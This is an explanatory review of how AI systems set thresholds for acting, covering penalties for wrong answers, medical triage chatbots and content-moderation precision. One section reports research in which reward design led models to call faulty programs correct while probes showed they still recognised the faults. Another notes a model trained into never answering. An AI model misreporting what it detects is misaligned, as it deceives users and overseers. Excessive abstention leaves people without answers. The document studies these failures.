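Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for wrong answers during training. They trained six versions of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The settings were otherwise the same, apart from small differences in the version without a penalty. These are the results for five of the versions:

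| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence above which answering pays | Accuracy when the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 91% | over 99% |
| 20 | 95% | model never answers |

The penalty caused the change, and most versions abstained mainly on hard puzzles. Those trained with penalties from 1 to 10 abstained on about 5% to 15% of easy puzzles and at least 60% of hard ones. A larger model trained on competition mathematics showed a similar but weaker pattern. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, its errors fell from 11.4% to 2.75% of questions, and its abstentions rose from almost none to 34%.

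The version trained with a penalty of 20 became too cautious. Never answering earns 0 points, but the version trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle even with a penalty of 20, so it was better to answer some puzzles than none. How long a model trains also affects how cautious it is. The version trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles at step 80 but on only 10% by step 300.

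*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty trains one threshold into a model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by varying the penalty during training and stating it in each prompt. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, the abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for separately trained models. Training with a constant penalty equal to the average worked slightly better, which suggests the model had mostly learned a threshold for the average penalty.

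### When only one answer needs proof

Rewards can also teach a model to under-report problems it can detect. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small models to judge whether computer programs were correct. Answering CORRECT always earned b points, even for a faulty program. Answering BUGGY earned r points only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, reporting the fault pays better only when

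p × r > b.

This condition depends on whether the model can prove the fault, not on how sure it is that a fault exists. If the two rewards are equal and the model can prove 70% of faults, it earns more by calling every program correct, even if it recognises every faulty one.

The researchers tested this rule on programs, logic problems and school mathematics. When p × r was greater than b at the start of training, no run ended with the model abandoning the honest answer. When p × r was much smaller than b, the honest answer usually disappeared. Just below the threshold, some models recovered because they became better at finding proofs before they stopped trying. When the researchers instead rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate, getting better at finding proofs brought no extra reward, and the model abandoned the honest answer in all nine runs below the threshold.

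In one set of logic problems, the models that collapsed still had the information they needed. A probe fitted before training still separated the two kinds of problem after it, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original cut-off, the probe misclassified most of the problems where the models were bluffing. Training had shifted the hidden states for those problems past the cut-off without mixing up the two groups.

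Training on one kind of case also changed the answers to the other. In the logic task, an update from one problem initially moved the answers to all problems by almost the same amount, as if they shared a single threshold. In the code task, this effect led models to call correct programs buggy. When the reward for proving faults was very high (p × r = 3b), they ended up doing so for about half of the correct programs. One model trained only on faulty programs soon called every correct program buggy.

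Too high a penalty had a similar effect in the mathematics task. The model, which started with 70% accuracy, kept answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was about 3 points, but it answered at most 3% of new problems when the penalty was about 9. At the higher penalty, a model should still answer when it is more than 90% confident, and one with 70% accuracy probably knew some problems that well. Most of these results come from one or two runs per setting, with models of at most 3.8 billion parameters.

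### Tracing a deployed model's threshold

None of these experiments shows which training data set a deployed model's threshold for escalating. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two experimental models that differ only in their safety training, where one learned when to refuse and the other learned to give safe answers. This design could isolate the effect of one part of training. The paper also compares two released models trained in these ways, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but they also differ in architecture, other training data and general ability.

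OLMo 2 and its training data are public. Its official fine-tuning strongly shifted the criterion towards answering "human" and lowered d′. Laubrock's smaller training run, which used about 2% of the conversations, did not reproduce the drop in d′. Laubrock suggests repeating the training with more of the original data, and adding or removing particular kinds of conversation to find the ones responsible.

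## Medical triage

Outside researchers studying a commercial health service can usually see only its advice, not its training data. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai's press release for the first independent safety test of the service.

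Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Clinicians call over-escalation over-triage and under-escalation under-triage.

### The ChatGPT Health test

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 patient scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. They presented each of the 60 versions in 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 replies.

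The service had to write a short explanation and then choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had set the correct level using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring levels, and for the other half only one. These are the results for the vignettes with a single correct level:

| Correct advice | Replies | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
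| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

In all 33 missed emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Of these, 28 involved an asthma attack and five diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. The researchers later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The service sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 replies.

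Measurements helped most with mild complaints, reducing over-triage of patients who could stay at home from 95% to 34%. They did not help with emergencies, where the service missed 56% of them with measurements and 47% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Naming the danger and advising a wait

The asthma patient was 36 years old, had been wheezing for 12 hours and used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, blood oxygen was slightly low, the patient could breathe out at only 62% of their best speed, and carbon dioxide in the blood was raised. Together these signs point to approaching respiratory failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote one reply in which ChatGPT Health called the carbon dioxide level "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", but wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". It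 noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

The replies about ketoacidosis also named the problem, describing it as an early or mild case and warning that it could get worse, but some still advised the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the model confused ketoacidosis with ordinary high blood sugar. If so, it lacked the knowledge that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

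The asthma reply looks more like the result of a misplaced threshold, but the service could name a warning sign without giving an emergency a high probability. The researchers asked how confident the service was in the triage level it had chosen, not how likely an emergency was, so the test provides no estimate of that likelihood to compare with the advice. The stated confidence was also nearly useless for spotting errors. It averaged 79% for correct replies and 76% for incorrect ones, and among replies to the same vignette it did not predict which were correct.

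Comments from friends or family mainly affected borderline cases. When someone played down the symptoms, the advice in these cases changed in 13% of replies, compared with 3% when no one did. Of all 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, so the comments seem to have made the advice less stable rather than consistently less cautious.

The service could also escalate by showing a banner for a suicide crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven scenarios in which patients described suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the patient gave only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also contained normal laboratory results. The laboratory results do not reduce the danger, so a threshold on the severity of the crisis cannot explain the difference.

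The researchers also report that the banner appeared more often for patients who had not thought of a method than for those who had. This evidence is weaker because the comparison depends largely on one scenario in each group.

### Recovering and stating the cost ratio

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, examined whether poor judgement or a badly placed threshold caused the missed emergencies. They reduced the four levels to the single question of whether the patient needs emergency care now. They excluded the vignettes for which the doctors had accepted either emergency care or a visit within 24–48 hours, which left 64 emergencies and 512 other cases.

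On this measure, ChatGPT Health had a hit rate of 48% and a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested was no longer available, so Yamin and colleagues compared its published answers with new answers from GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly used. They also tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The probabilities these models gave ranked the cases very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. Without instructions about how serious each kind of error was, the other model families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Yamin and colleagues concluded that the differences came mostly from the models' implicit preferences rather than their ability to recognise an emergency.

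The researchers estimated those preferences as cost ratios, using the method from the earlier work on revealed costs. This method compares a model's decisions only with its own stated probabilities. Because it doesn't require correct answers, they could use 1,248 cases, including the borderline ones and the textbook emergencies.

Yamin and colleagues tested six models at three reasoning settings, giving 18 configurations. They could generally reproduce 80% to 100% of a configuration's decisions from its stated probabilities and a single ratio that weighs the harm of a missed emergency against that of a needless referral. The default ratio varied with the model and the amount of reasoning, but every configuration treated a missed emergency as worse.

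The researchers then stated the costs in the prompt. For example, they told the model that a missed emergency cost 10 and an unnecessary visit cost 1, and asked it to minimise the expected cost. They tried seven ratios of the first cost to the second, from 100 to 1/100. With ratios of 5 or 10, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

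The 18 configurations followed these instructions to different degrees:

- GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely, even with minimal reasoning.
- GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed it closely over most of the range when they could reason first. Without reasoning they hardly responded, and kept referring patients at low probabilities even when the prompt made needless referrals expensive.
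- Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction at every reasoning setting, but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

Stating the probability threshold instead of the costs gave similar results. Both prompts specified which rule to apply, so the experiment shows that capable models can follow a stated policy, but not that they would choose a suitable one for a patient who only describes symptoms.

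### What a threshold leaves unexplained

A threshold that was too high can explain only part of ChatGPT Health's failure. Yamin and colleagues found that the service's results fell below the ROC curve for GPT-5-mini's probabilities, so it caught fewer emergencies than those probabilities allowed at the same false-alarm rate. If the threshold had been the only fault, the results would have fallen on the curve.

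We can estimate the size of this gap with signal detection theory. The service's hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 1.25 and a criterion for emergency referral of about +0.67. Even the lowest AUC in the reported range, 0.95, corresponds to a d′ of 2.33 if the evidence forms bell curves of equal width. A model with that d′ could catch about 85% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of 10%. To catch 95%, it would have to refer about 25% of non-emergency patients, compared with about 65% for a model with the service's d′.

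Stating costs to GPT-5-mini also seems to have done more than change its threshold. A lower threshold would normally have raised both hits and false alarms, but only hits rose. The instructions may have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities.

If the recovered defaults of all 18 configurations, including those of GPT-5-mini, favoured referral, the underlying model's defaults do not explain why the product's threshold for referral was so high. OpenAI's instructions to the model or its other safeguards could have raised the threshold, but the company has not disclosed them. The form of the question could also have mattered, because Ramaswamy and colleagues asked for one of four levels with an explanation, while Yamin and colleagues asked for only a yes or no.

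All of these estimates depend on very few emergencies. The 64 replies came from four vignettes, two versions each of the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios. If the replies were independent, the margin of error on the 52% miss rate would be about 12 percentage points. But one of the journal's reviewers told Ramaswamy and colleagues that the 16 conditions barely changed the advice, so the 960 replies were not really separate tests. The miss rates for the four vignettes were 0%, 31%, 81% and 94%, and their average is a poor guide to how often the service would miss emergencies in general. The AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 have the same weakness, since they measure how well the models ranked these four vignettes above the others.

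Sorting patients into four levels takes three cut-offs. ChatGPT Health sent most of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor, so it appears to have set the lowest cut-off too low. It also kept half of the emergencies out of the emergency department, so it appears to have set the highest one too high. Making the service more cautious at every level would catch more emergencies but send even more people with sore throats to a doctor.

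The yes-or-no analysis hides this problem because it treats the three lower levels as one. Nearly all the false alarms it counts are patients the service sent to the emergency department when they needed to see a doctor within a few days. The many patients with mild complaints who received an unnecessary appointment count as correct.

A model may also choose middle levels when it is unsure, because a middle level is never far from the correct one. Another of the journal's reviewers suggested that extreme cases are rare in the training data, which would make the model more likely to be unsure about them.

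Even the errors at the highest cut-off came partly from the service's difficulty in telling emergencies from less urgent cases. The service sent 22 of 32 patients with Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness of one side of the face, to the emergency department, though doctors had judged a visit within 24–48 hours to be enough. It sent only four of the 32 asthma patients there. A cut-off low enough to catch the asthma cases would probably also have sent almost everyone with Bell's palsy. When emergencies are compared only with patients who needed a doctor within 24–48 hours, the service's d′ falls to about 0.7.

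### How the answer format changes the result

Patients do not normally ask a chatbot to reply with a letter from A to D. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only one of the 16 conditions, with no comment from family and no obstacle to care. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer, and had two AI judges convert free-text replies to the four-level scale. The last column covers the four emergency vignettes:

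| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original format | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 84% | 21% |

The 50% figure is close to the rate for ChatGPT Health, but it makes the replies look more alarming than they were. Every reply that the judges scored as too low was rated "within 24–48 hours", although the models had typically told the patient to be seen the same day. The scale has no level between 24–48 hours and "now". Many replies also told the patient when to seek more urgent care, for example by going to the emergency department if a ketone test was high or if they could not do the test, but the judges had to score only the main recommendation.

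When the models had to answer the same patient-style message with one letter, they chose the emergency department for every case of ketoacidosis and for asthma with measurements. They under-triaged most cases of asthma without measurements in every format. However, a clinician who reviewed a sample of the replies disagreed that the asthma patient without measurements needed the emergency department immediately. If that clinician is right, many of the failures attributed to ChatGPT Health were reasonable advice.

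This defence is weaker for the asthma case with measurements, because the format alone cannot explain ChatGPT Health's failure there. In the original format, the six newer models sent this patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs, but ChatGPT Health did so in only three of its 16 replies.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies in the one condition they used. That comparison overstates its performance, because one of its three correct answers was for the asthma case without measurements, which it got wrong in all 15 other conditions.

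Forcing models to answer with a letter can also make them less cautious. In the same researchers' experiment with a different asthma scenario, three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text replies, but in only four, six and none of 25 when they had to choose a letter. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation improves triage performance, but the current version withdraws this as a general claim.

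The researchers could not determine how much of the difference between formats came from the advice and how much from the scoring, because each format produced a new reply and judges scored only the free-text replies. The results show that an under-triage rate measured in one format may not apply to another. The researchers did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so the results do not show how it would have performed in free text.

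### Where the format acts inside a model

A second paper, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), looked for the effect of the format inside three open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. It compared two explanations: the format might change how a model represents the patient's case, or how the model turns that representation into an answer.

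They trained linear probes to detect whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. On the hidden states for the case description, the probes had AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. On the hidden state just before the answer, the information was weaker:

| | Case description | Before a letter | Before a free-text reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
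| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which split a hidden state into many features, often with recognisable meanings. The features they identified as medical were active while the models processed the case but inactive just before they chose a letter. In the Gemma models, the features that responded most strongly to the answer instructions accounted for over 91% of the direct effect on the letters' scores. This supports the second explanation, that the format has its effect mostly when the model selects its answer.

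The evidence has several limits. Both prompts began with the same case description, and these models process text from left to right, so the hidden states for that description had to be identical whatever instructions followed. The probes may also have had an easy task, because their training data included the other version of the same patient scenario. The information weakened about equally in the two formats, so that alone cannot explain why the answers differed. When the researchers altered the features in the smaller Gemma model that were most closely tied to the format, at most two of 60 answers changed.

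The same answer format can cause different problems in different models. Gemma 3 4B was 17 percentage points more accurate when answering in free text than when choosing a letter, but Gemma 3 12B was 10 points less accurate in free text and Qwen was 7 points less accurate. Gemma 3 4B often chose "within weeks" when the correct answer was "within 24–48 hours". Shuffling which letter stood for which option raised its accuracy from 55% to 70%, close to its 72% in free text. Part of its apparent under-triage therefore came from how letters were assigned to the options.

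### Hospital patients and newer models

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, which gave seven models real patients' records from 39,375 visits to a Greek emergency department. The models assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level urgency scale, and predicted whether the patient needed admission to hospital. The researchers compared the answers with the decisions of the department's doctors.

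All seven models rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did, by 0.15 to 0.74 levels on average. Their decisions about admission did not all lean the same way. The values of d′ and c below follow from the approximate rates that Nedos and colleagues report, with admission as the response:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 24% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
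| Qwen 3 | 79% | 43% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 Instant | below 25% | 15% | below 0.4 | above +0.8 |

GPT-5 Instant rated patients as slightly too urgent, but its threshold for admitting them was very high. A model may be cautious in one decision but not in another, even for the same patients. Lowering its admission threshold would not have helped much, because it could barely distinguish the patients whom doctors admitted from the rest. Qwen distinguished them better, but its threshold for admission was too low. Raising it would have prevented many needless admissions but missed more patients who needed to be admitted.

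The comparison has a weakness that the vignettes do not have. The doctors could see the patients, but the models had only what the doctors wrote down, and some records lacked vital signs. The doctors' decisions may also have been wrong, and the researchers did not follow the patients to find out.

There is even less evidence from patients who use triage software before seeing anyone. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four studies of such tools in everyday use, published from 2015 to November 2025. All four studied software that followed fixed rules or decision trees, not language models. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17% and over-triage from 8% to 29%.

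Even these ranges are hard to interpret, because the four studies defined errors differently. The tool with the 17% under-triage rate also had the highest rate of "safe" triage, 97.6%, because its evaluators counted most of the under-triaged cases as safe. None of the four studies systematically assessed harm to patients.

Newer chatbots still miss emergencies in free text. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots through their public websites. Fifty of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians judged the replies without knowing which model had written them, using a five-level scale with a separate level for same-day care:

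| Emergency questions | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable advice on urgency | 84% | 72% | 62% |
| Under-triage | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Remaining replies | 8% | 12% | 16% |

The remaining replies cannot be over-triage, because no level is more urgent than an emergency, so on the researchers' scale they must be replies with no clear advice about when or where to seek care. The share of emergencies that the chatbots failed to escalate therefore seems to be about twice the under-triage rate for ChatGPT-5.5 and somewhat less than twice for the others.

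These rates are well below the 52% for ChatGPT Health, but the difference does not measure progress, because the questions, the scale and the type of service all differed. The estimates are also rough because they are based on 50 emergencies. An under-triage rate of 8% is four replies out of 50, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

Xiao and colleagues asked every question again several days later. The advice changed in a clinically important way for 6% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 11% with Gemini and 15% with Grok. Random variation in the replies could cause this, but the companies may also have changed their services between the two rounds.

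### Models that misjudge the urgency itself

Some triage failures begin before the threshold for acting matters. Nurses usually learn about a patient step by step, starting with the chief complaint, the main reason for the visit. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations and 50 conversations written by clinicians. The models rated the patient's urgency after the first four turns, which covered the chief complaint, and at four later points.

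The researchers measured agreement with the correct ratings on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when they received a complete patient record. They scored lower when they received conversations, and including more of the conversation did not significantly improve their scores. Removing the opening turns changed the ratings at every later point, but removing turns from the middle had little effect.

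In another test, the models and three experienced clinicians could decide when they had heard enough to give a rating. The clinicians tended to wait longer. On the same 50 simulated conversations, the clinicians scored at least 0.89 and the best model scored 0.295. The conversations therefore contained enough information for the right rating.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could both list warning signs from the later turns, and they found more in the more urgent cases. But in the four open models, the probability of the correct rating fell as the conversation went on. By the end, its geometric mean was between about a half and a sixth of what it had been after the first four turns.

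Like ChatGPT Health, these models could name warning signs without giving them enough weight, and their ratings clustered near the middle of the scale. But Srirag and colleagues measured the probabilities behind the ratings and found that the judgement itself got worse. Changing the cut-offs would not make a model use the later evidence. Step-by-step reasoning, a prompt that asked for a plan first, and a majority vote over five answers also did not help the models benefit from hearing more of the conversation.

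## Content moderation, refusals and security alerts

Social networks and security teams screen far more cases than people could check by hand. Because only a small share of those cases need action, even a good screen can produce mostly false alarms, which take up the time of the few reviewers available.

### Why most alarms are false

Attackers exploit only a small share of known software flaws. According to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, 495 flaws showed their first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of newly published flaws. The share that attackers will ever exploit may differ, because exploitation can begin long after publication, but 1.4% will serve as an example. The rate was almost the same for flaws discovered with AI tools, at 14 of 1,061.

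Suppose a language model screens 10,000 flaws, of which attackers will exploit 140. With a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it marks 133 of the 140 dangerous flaws as urgent, but also 493 of the other 9,860. Its precision, the share of marked flaws that attackers will exploit, is therefore 133 out of 626, or 21%. Catching every dangerous flaw would raise this to just 22%. Marking fewer flaws could raise it to 50%, but the hit rate would fall to 85% if the model were no better at telling dangerous flaws from the rest.

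In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson argued that a detector's false-alarm rate limits its usefulness much more than its hit rate does, because almost everything that happens on a computer network is harmless.

A threshold can be right even when its precision is low. Treating the 626 marked flaws as urgent is better than ignoring them if overlooking a dangerous flaw is more than 3.7 times as bad as a needless urgent repair. Only about 1 in 1,300 of the unmarked flaws is dangerous, so treating those as urgent too would make sense only if overlooking a dangerous flaw were over 1,300 times as bad as a needless urgent repair.

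Security researchers often use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false. *CORTEX* (2025) cites estimates of this share from 40% to nearly 99%. Even when 99% of a detector's alerts are false, it can still be flagging only a tiny fraction of harmless events.

Repeated decisions make a false alarm more likely. *FLAME* (2025), which describes a system for moderating chatbot conversations, calculates that a false-alarm rate of 1% per message gives a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm in a five-message chat. In use, the share of chats with a false alarm was only about 1.8 times the rate per message, so the errors were not spread evenly over the chats.

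False alarms also distort estimates of how common harmful content is. If 1% of posts break a rule, and a model catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of the other posts, it will flag about 1.8% of all posts. A platform that used this figure as its estimate would overstate the problem by almost 80%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the general formula, but adds that the false alarms in its setting were mostly borderline cases and rarely innocent posts. Wrongly flagging a borderline post does less harm.

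### Moderators with the same discrimination

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave language models about 1,400 items from seven public safety tests and asked whether to flag each one. Half of the items were harmful. The values of d′ and c below follow from Hu's average error rates, with flagging as the response:

| | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
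| Qwen2.5-32B | 91% | 19% | 86% | 2.25 | −0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75% | 6% | 85% | 2.26 | +0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 81% | 10% | 86% | 2.16 | +0.22 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46% | 10% | 68% | 1.19 | +0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 85% | 54% | 0.40 | −1.23 |

Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4.1 mini separate harmful from harmless items equally well (they have the same d′) and are nearly equally accurate, but GPT-4.1 mini misses almost three times as many harmful items and flags less than a third as many harmless ones. Changing either model's threshold would make it behave much like the other. Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly everything, and its d′ is so low that even the best threshold would give it an accuracy of only about 58%.

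The choice between Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4.1 mini depends on how common harmful posts are. On Hu's balanced test, Qwen2.5-32B is better if a miss is at least 0.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Real platforms have far fewer harmful posts. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, judged 2.7% of a random sample from the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. If the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 such posts would give these results:

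| | Harmful posts caught | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 247 | 23 | 1,810 | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 203 | 67 | 555 | 27% |

Qwen2.5-32B would now be better only if a miss were about 29 times as bad as a false alarm. Error rates in practice would probably differ, because several of the seven tests use deliberately difficult items, while most ordinary posts are easy to judge.

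Hu also compares the models' expected loss from errors, and finds that OLMo-2-7B has the lowest when at most 5% of content is harmful. But if wrongly flagging a harmless post is as bad as missing a harmful one, flagging nothing would do better. With 5% harmful content, OLMo-2-7B would be wrong about 12% of posts, compared with 5% for a platform that flagged nothing.

OLMo-2-7B also had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, even though it missed over half of the harmful items. Hu then recalibrated each model by dividing its log-odds of flagging by a constant fitted to that model. This cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no decisions, because dividing log-odds by a positive constant never moves a probability across 50%.

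OLMo-2-7B's tendency not to flag may partly be a bias towards one of the answer letters. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and test, the main direction of error reversed in four, all involving OLMo-2-7B or Gemma-2-9B.

Developers also train models called guards specifically for moderation. The four guards in Hu's comparison flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models did on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%. A high threshold could explain these misses, but ShieldGemma may also have missed items because its policy covers only four kinds of harm.

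### Applying a platform's written policy

Majumdar and colleagues gave models Bluesky's moderation policy along with each post's text and images. They compared the models' decisions with their own. These are results for the random sample of 1,000 posts, with approximate false-alarm rates, d′ and c calculated from the published figures:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
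| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 1.5% | 55% | 0.60 | 2.6 | +0.9 |
| Llama 4 | 83% | 5% | 30% | 0.44 | 2.6 | +0.4 |
| Mistral | 88% | 8% | 22% | 0.35 | 2.6 | +0.1 |
| Shieldstral | 96% | 33% | 7% | 0.13 | 2.2 | −0.7 |

Gemini 3.5 and Mistral have about the same discrimination, but Gemini 3.5 has a much higher F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, because their thresholds differ. Gemini 3.5's threshold would suit a platform that considers a missed post about 4 times as bad as a needless flag. The corresponding ratio is about 14 for Llama 4, 26 for Mistral and 150 for Shieldstral, a safety model based on Mistral.

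The sample contained fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so each d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.5. A second sample, of 1,000 posts that resembled ones Bluesky had already labelled, supports the comparison. About 35% of these posts were unsafe. Gemini 3.5 had a d′ of 2.3 on this sample, the Llama and Mistral models both had 2.1, and the three models' criteria were in the same order as before.

Bluesky's own moderation system raised no false alarms in the random sample but caught only 12% of the unsafe posts. Either it had a far higher threshold for labelling a post, or it did not check for some kinds of harm.

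F1 can also stay almost the same while the threshold moves. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the written rules with examples of past decisions, GPT-5.6's F1 rose only from 0.41 to 0.42, but its hit rate rose from 58% to 88% and its false-alarm rate from under 4% to about 6%.

More detailed written rules raised F1 and roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. Majumdar and colleagues report only those two measures for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the rules made the models better at telling unsafe posts from safe ones. When unsafe posts are rare, a higher threshold for flagging can raise F1 by itself.

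A model can also flag too much under one rule and too little under another. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked models to judge the same text under one rule at a time, including a rule on offensive wording and another on harmful intent. On a collection of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% of violations of the wording rule but only 25% of violations of the intent rule. Yet its accuracy was higher for intent (92%) than for wording (57%).

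Zhang and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, but their accuracy figures imply that Gemini flagged at least 43% of the comments that did not break the wording rule and at most 8% of those that did not break the intent rule. Its criterion for flagging was therefore −0.6 or lower for wording and +1.0 or higher for intent.

Some of this difference may come from the labels. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score features of each comment, then used fixed formulas to turn the scores into the labels they treated as correct. On another dataset, labels made this way matched existing human labels in 86% of cases for wording and 75% for intent.

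### Leaving, reviewing or removing a post

A platform can leave a post up, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Let c_miss be the cost of leaving a harmful post up, c_removal the cost of removing a harmless one, and c_review the cost of a review. If reviewers always decide correctly, review is the cheapest option when the probability p that the post is harmful satisfies

c_review / c_miss < p < 1 − c_review / c_removal.

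Suppose that leaving a harmful post up costs 10, removing a harmless one costs 5, and a review costs 0.5. The platform should leave a post up when p, the probability that it is harmful, is below 5%, remove it when p is above 90%, and send the rest to a reviewer. If a review costs 2, the range for review shrinks to between 20% and 60%. If a review costs more than about 3.3, the platform should review nothing and remove posts when p is above 33%, the threshold from the ordinary cost rule.

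Each review costs the platform the reviewer's wages. When the queue is full, it also leaves another post unread, so the reviewer can't prevent harm that they could have prevented there. A platform that is short of reviewers therefore has to raise the probability threshold for sending them a post. In the Bluesky sample, Gemini 3.5 flagged about 3% of posts and Mistral about 10%, so reviewing all of Mistral's flags would take roughly three times as many people as reviewing all of Gemini's.

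Reviewers help most when a model is less confident about the items it gets wrong. Hu calculated that if people took over the half of the items on which each model was least confident, the error rate on the remaining items would fall from 14% to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B. This method treats all errors as equally bad, and few platforms could afford to have people read half of their posts.

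Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated how many reviewers a large platform would need. They had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from samples representing a full day on Twitter in September 2022. Only 0.29% were hateful. When GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets, its precision was very low. Older classifiers give each tweet a score, but no cut-off produced both high precision and a high hit rate.

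The scores were still useful for choosing which tweets to review. The highest-scoring 3.2% contained about half of the hateful tweets. For every million tweets, reviewers could read 32,000 and find about 1,450 of the 2,900 hateful ones, which is about one hateful tweet for every 22 they read.

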